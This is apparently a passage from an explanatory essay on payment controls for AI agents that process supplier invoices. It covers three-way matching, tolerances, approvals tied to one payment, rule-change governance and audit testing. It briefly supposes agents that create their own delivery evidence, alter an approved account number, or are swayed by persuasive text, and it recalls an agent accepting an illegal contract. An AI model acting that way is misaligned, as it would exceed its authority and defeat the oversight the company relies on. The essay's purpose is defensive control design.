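A similar problem arises when a rule depends on a model's confidence score, as in COSO's example of automatic posting, because the score may vary between runs. With a fixed threshold of 95%, an agent that scores the same match at 96% on one run and 94% on the next will post it the first time and hold it the second. COSO advises companies to consider first whether conventional automation would be more reliable than generative AI for the task. Conventional automation is usually more reliable for comparing an invoice with an order.

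### Matching the order, the delivery and the invoice

The best-known application control for supplier payments is the three-way match, which compares the purchase order, the record of goods received and the invoice. Oracle's *Two-, Three-, and Four-way Matching* states it as three conditions:

- quantity billed ≤ quantity ordered
- invoice price ≤ order price
- quantity billed ≤ quantity received

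The company can allow small differences. A four-way match also requires that the quantity billed not exceed the quantity accepted after inspection.

Suppose the company ordered 100 units at $482 and the supplier billed for all 100, but the warehouse received only 96. The invoice meets the first two conditions and fails the third. The records support a payment of 96 × $482, or $46,272, and the $48,200 invoice exceeds that by $1,928, or 4.2%. A 2% tolerance allows at most $47,197.44, so the software holds the invoice.

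According to Workday's *Matching*, a training chapter for the company's business software, the invoice then waits until someone resolves the difference or overrides the hold. The software also repeats the match when the order or delivery record changes. If the four missing units arrive a week later and the warehouse records them, the invoice can proceed without anyone deciding whether the shortage mattered.

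Now suppose all 100 units arrived. The invoice meets all three conditions, and the company pays $48,200 to the impostor, because none of the conditions covers the bank account. The *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (GAO, 2026) lists three objectives for processing information: completeness, accuracy and validity. The payment would look complete and accurate, because the books would show the right amount for goods that arrived. It would not be valid, because the company owes the impostor nothing.

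Catching this requires a separate rule. The payment system can compare the account on each payment with the one it last used for that supplier. If they differ, it can block the payment until someone confirms the new account by an independent route. The rule can require the telephone system's log to show a call to the supplier's old number, but somebody still has to make the call and decide whether the answer is convincing.

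The three-way match also depends on different parties supplying the records. Normally a buyer writes the order, the warehouse counts the goods and the supplier sends the invoice. If one agent writes the order, records the delivery and enters the invoice, the figures will agree because they all came from that agent.

Workday lets companies add a step in which the person processing an invoice creates a missing delivery record, and recommends this step where employees record their own deliveries. If a company assigned the step to the agent that prepares payments, that agent could create the missing evidence for an invoice it was processing. Matching invoices to delivery records therefore depends on segregation of duties at an earlier stage.

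### Which approvals reduce to rules?

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on digital wallets that agents can use to make payments on a blockchain, separates questions that rules can settle from those that require judgment. Rules can establish whether a payee is on an approved list, whether the amount is under a limit and whether the agent may use a particular financial instrument. Interpreting the agent's mandate takes judgment, as does deciding whether a payee is appropriate and not merely allowed. The table applies the same division to the invoice.

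| Question | Can a rule settle it? | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Are there an order and a delivery record? | Yes | Whether the records are true |
| Does the amount agree with them? | Yes, within a tolerance | Whether the difference has a good explanation |
| Is the payment within the agent's limit? | Yes | Whether the limit is sensible |
| Has the company already paid this invoice? | Usually | Whether two similar invoices cover separate deliveries |
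| Did the company need 100 units? | No | What the units are for and how many are in stock |
| Is $482 a fair price? | Only in part | Quality, urgency and what other suppliers charge |
| Should the company accept an unusual contract? | No | What the terms mean and whether they are legal |

A company could write a rule that blocks any price more than 5% above last year's. This would stop some overcharging, but it would also block justified increases and allow prices that were too high from the start. When the three-way match accepts $482, it relies on the judgment of whoever agreed to that price. If the clerk who operates both agents also negotiates with suppliers, the match will accept whatever price he negotiated.

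Rules also cover only what someone anticipated. The illegal onion contract in Anthropic's shop experiment was worth only $260, so it would have passed almost any spending limit. To block it, someone would have needed to know about the law and write a rule for it.

A spending limit also does little to prevent payment to the wrong payee. *APort Vault* (2026), which tests controls on agents' payments, includes a policy that allows payments of up to $50,000 to any recipient. A company with that policy would send $48,200 to the impostor without breaking any rule. Other policies in the test restrict the agent to named recipients and smaller amounts. A list of approved recipients would help only if it included their account numbers, because the impostor uses the name of a genuine supplier.

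Rules can settle the routine cases and leave the rest to people. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, the software runs eight checks in a fixed order, including checks on the payment's size, the time of day, the recipient's address and the remaining budget. It approves a request that passes all eight, and a person reviews any request that no policy permits.

The order and timing of such checks matter when many agents work at once. Suppose the day's budget has $60,000 left and two agents each request $48,200 at the same moment. Each request fits the budget on its own, so software that checked both before deducting either would approve $96,400. AESP avoids this by checking the budget and reserving the money in one uninterrupted step.

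### False rejections and exceptions

Rules also hold up legitimate invoices. Sage Intacct's *Match tolerances overview* explains that a partial delivery can fall outside the quantity tolerance because the company has received too little. If the supplier sends 60 of 100 ordered units on Monday and the other 40 on Thursday, an employee may have to override the exception on Monday's delivery even though nothing is wrong.

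One wrong setting can hold up many transactions at once. In another of COSO's examples, a company used AI to match sales and purchases between its subsidiaries. An incorrect currency conversion setting made the system flag multiple matches as exceptions, which delayed the month-end accounts by two days.

If a company makes 200 payments a day and the match holds 10% of them, someone has to investigate 20 invoices. At six minutes each, that takes two hours a day, so managers have a reason to widen the tolerance. Raising it from 2% to 5% would clear many harmless differences, but the company would also pay the full $48,200 for 96 units.

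Even a 2% tolerance can be expensive. If the company's payments average $5,000, it spends $1 million a day. Suppliers could then overcharge it by up to $20,000 a day without triggering a hold. The actual loss should be much lower, since most suppliers do not try to exploit the tolerance.

Workday lets companies limit the total difference on an invoice as well as the difference on each line. With a tolerance of $5 a line and $10 an invoice, six lines that are each $3 too high would pass separately, but the $18 total would stop the payment.

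A better rule can sometimes remove the false rejections without allowing larger losses. For the partial delivery, the company could compare the quantity billed with the total received so far, instead of comparing each delivery with the whole order. An invoice for 60 units would then pass on Monday. The company can find which rules need this kind of repair by counting overrides by reason.

The remaining exceptions still require judgment. Workday allows a separate approval for overrides, typically by the head of accounts payable or a finance manager, and lets the user give a reason. If the company gives this task to the checking agent instead, the $48,200 payment again depends on a model's judgment, and persuasive text can affect the result. These cases are also likely to be harder than the rest because the records disagree. A person outside the clerk's control should decide them, at least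 when the difference is large or concerns a bank account.

### Tying an approval to one payment

When a person approves a payment, fixed rules can ensure that the company makes that payment and no other. In *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for designing agent systems, a bank's customer reviews the payment details in the bank's own interface. The approval applies to a particular payee, account, amount, currency and payment date, under stated conditions. Before any money moves, the bank's payment service checks the approval record and the current rules, and the agent has no credential to bypass this check. If any detail has changed, the customer has to approve the payment again.

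If the orchestrator changes the account number after the supervisor has approved the payment, the payment service rejects the payment because the number no longer matches the approval. It would also reject the payment if the amount had risen by a dollar. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the agent and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account.

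The approval must also be valid for only one payment. A second payment of $48,200 to the same account would match every detail of the first, so an approval that stayed valid would allow both, for a total of $96,400. The payment service should mark the approval as used in the same step in which it commits to making the payment.

Duplicate payments can happen without dishonesty. If the connection to the bank fails just after the agent sends a payment, the agent may not know whether it went through and may try again. One policy in *APort Vault* requires an idempotency code, which lets the payment system recognise the second request as a repeat of the first. *AI-GRACE* holds payments whose outcome is unclear until someone reconciles them. It also blocks new payments if a required control fails or the system cannot keep a lasting record.

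These measures protect the approver's decision but do not improve it. If the supervisor approves the impostor's account, the payment service will send the money to that account.

### Whoever can change the rules

Once rules decide most payments, the people who can change the rules or the data behind them hold much of the power that approvers used to have. A clerk who cannot approve the $48,200 invoice may still get it paid by changing a rule or the data behind a rule.

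| What the clerk can change | What could happen to the invoice |
|---|---|
| The tolerance, from 2% to 5% | The company pays for four units it never received |
| The order or delivery record | A held invoice passes when the software repeats the match |
| The supplier's bank account | The match passes and the money goes to a thief |
| The rule on confirming new accounts | Nobody has to call the supplier |

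The second row includes corrections that honest employees make every day. Workday notes that some organisations prefer to correct the order or delivery record to match the invoice instead of overriding the exception. This keeps purchasing data accurate when the invoice is right, but an employee who can both process invoices and edit these records can change them to match a false invoice.

A company should therefore count anyone who can change these items as able to obtain an approval when it works out the smallest set of parties who can complete a payment. If the clerk who operates the agent that enters payments can also raise the tolerance or edit supplier accounts, he may be able to complete a fraudulent payment alone, even though a fixed rule approves it.

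COSO suggests that several parties approve any change to a posting threshold and that sampling follow. The same procedure would suit the tolerance on invoices. The finance chief and the head of purchasing might both have to agree to raise the tolerance to 5%, and someone else would then sample the payments that the old tolerance would have held.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes building a similar requirement into the rules. Raising a threshold counts as a new policy that needs its own authorisation, and the policy specifies who can give it. The system also records which version of which rule permitted each action. An auditor could then see that the company paid the invoice under a 5% tolerance that was in force for only two days.

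Approval requirements also have to cover new rules. In AESP, the software approves a request if any active policy permits it, which lets a company keep separate policies for daily work and emergencies. If the daily policy has a $10,000 limit and someone adds a temporary policy with a $50,000 limit, the $48,200 payment can go through without anyone changing the original limit.

Focusing people's attention on rule changes is practical because there are few of them to review. A company that makes 200 payments a day may change its tolerances only a few times a year, so two people can spend an hour on each change. Mistakes are more serious, though, because one bad change affects every later payment. Supplier accounts change much more often, so checking those changes will still take people's time.

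### Testing a rule and testing an agent

A fixed rule is much easier to test than an agent. For the delivery of 96 units, an auditor can submit an invoice for $47,197.44, which the software should pass, and one for $47,197.45, which it should hold. With a few cases for the other conditions, these tests show how the match will treat similar invoices until something changes.

Two correct answers from an agent show very little, because it may respond differently next time. To conclude with 95% confidence that an agent approves fewer than 1% of a certain type of bad invoice, an auditor would need 299 independent test cases with no wrong approvals. The result would apply only to invoices like those tested.

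Because automated controls are stable, the PCAOB lets auditors test an application control once and rely on the result in later years without repeating the test, a practice called benchmarking. The auditor must verify that the control has not changed. The company's controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor must continue to test them. Benchmarking works especially well for purchased software whose code the customer cannot alter.

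The auditor still has to repeat the original test eventually. The PCAOB sets no fixed interval, but the consultancy Protiviti (2022) reports that three years is generally considered appropriate. It adds that benchmarking is unsuitable for some automated controls, typically those in high-risk areas such as revenue.

A change in the business can also make an unchanged control ineffective. The PCAOB's example is a control designed for files with only positive amounts, which stops working when credits appear. A company that tested its match only on invoices should test it again before using it for suppliers' credit notes.

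An approving agent would struggle to meet the conditions for benchmarking. The developer of a hosted model may update it, and the company may be unable to verify that nothing relevant has changed. The agent's decisions also depend on its instructions, memory and documents, which can change from one payment to the next.

Auditors may soon examine the surrounding systems more closely. PCAOB amendments published in the Federal Register (2024) emphasise controls over information technology. They were due to apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

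The PCAOB notes that an automated control may also depend on files, tables and settings, so a stable program is not enough. Its example is software that calculates interest from a table of rates. If a rate is wrong, the interest will be wrong even if the program works correctly. For the $48,200 invoice, the supplier's record is the equivalent of that table. The match can pass every test while the record contains the thief's account number, so the auditor also has to find out who changed the number and who confirmed the change.
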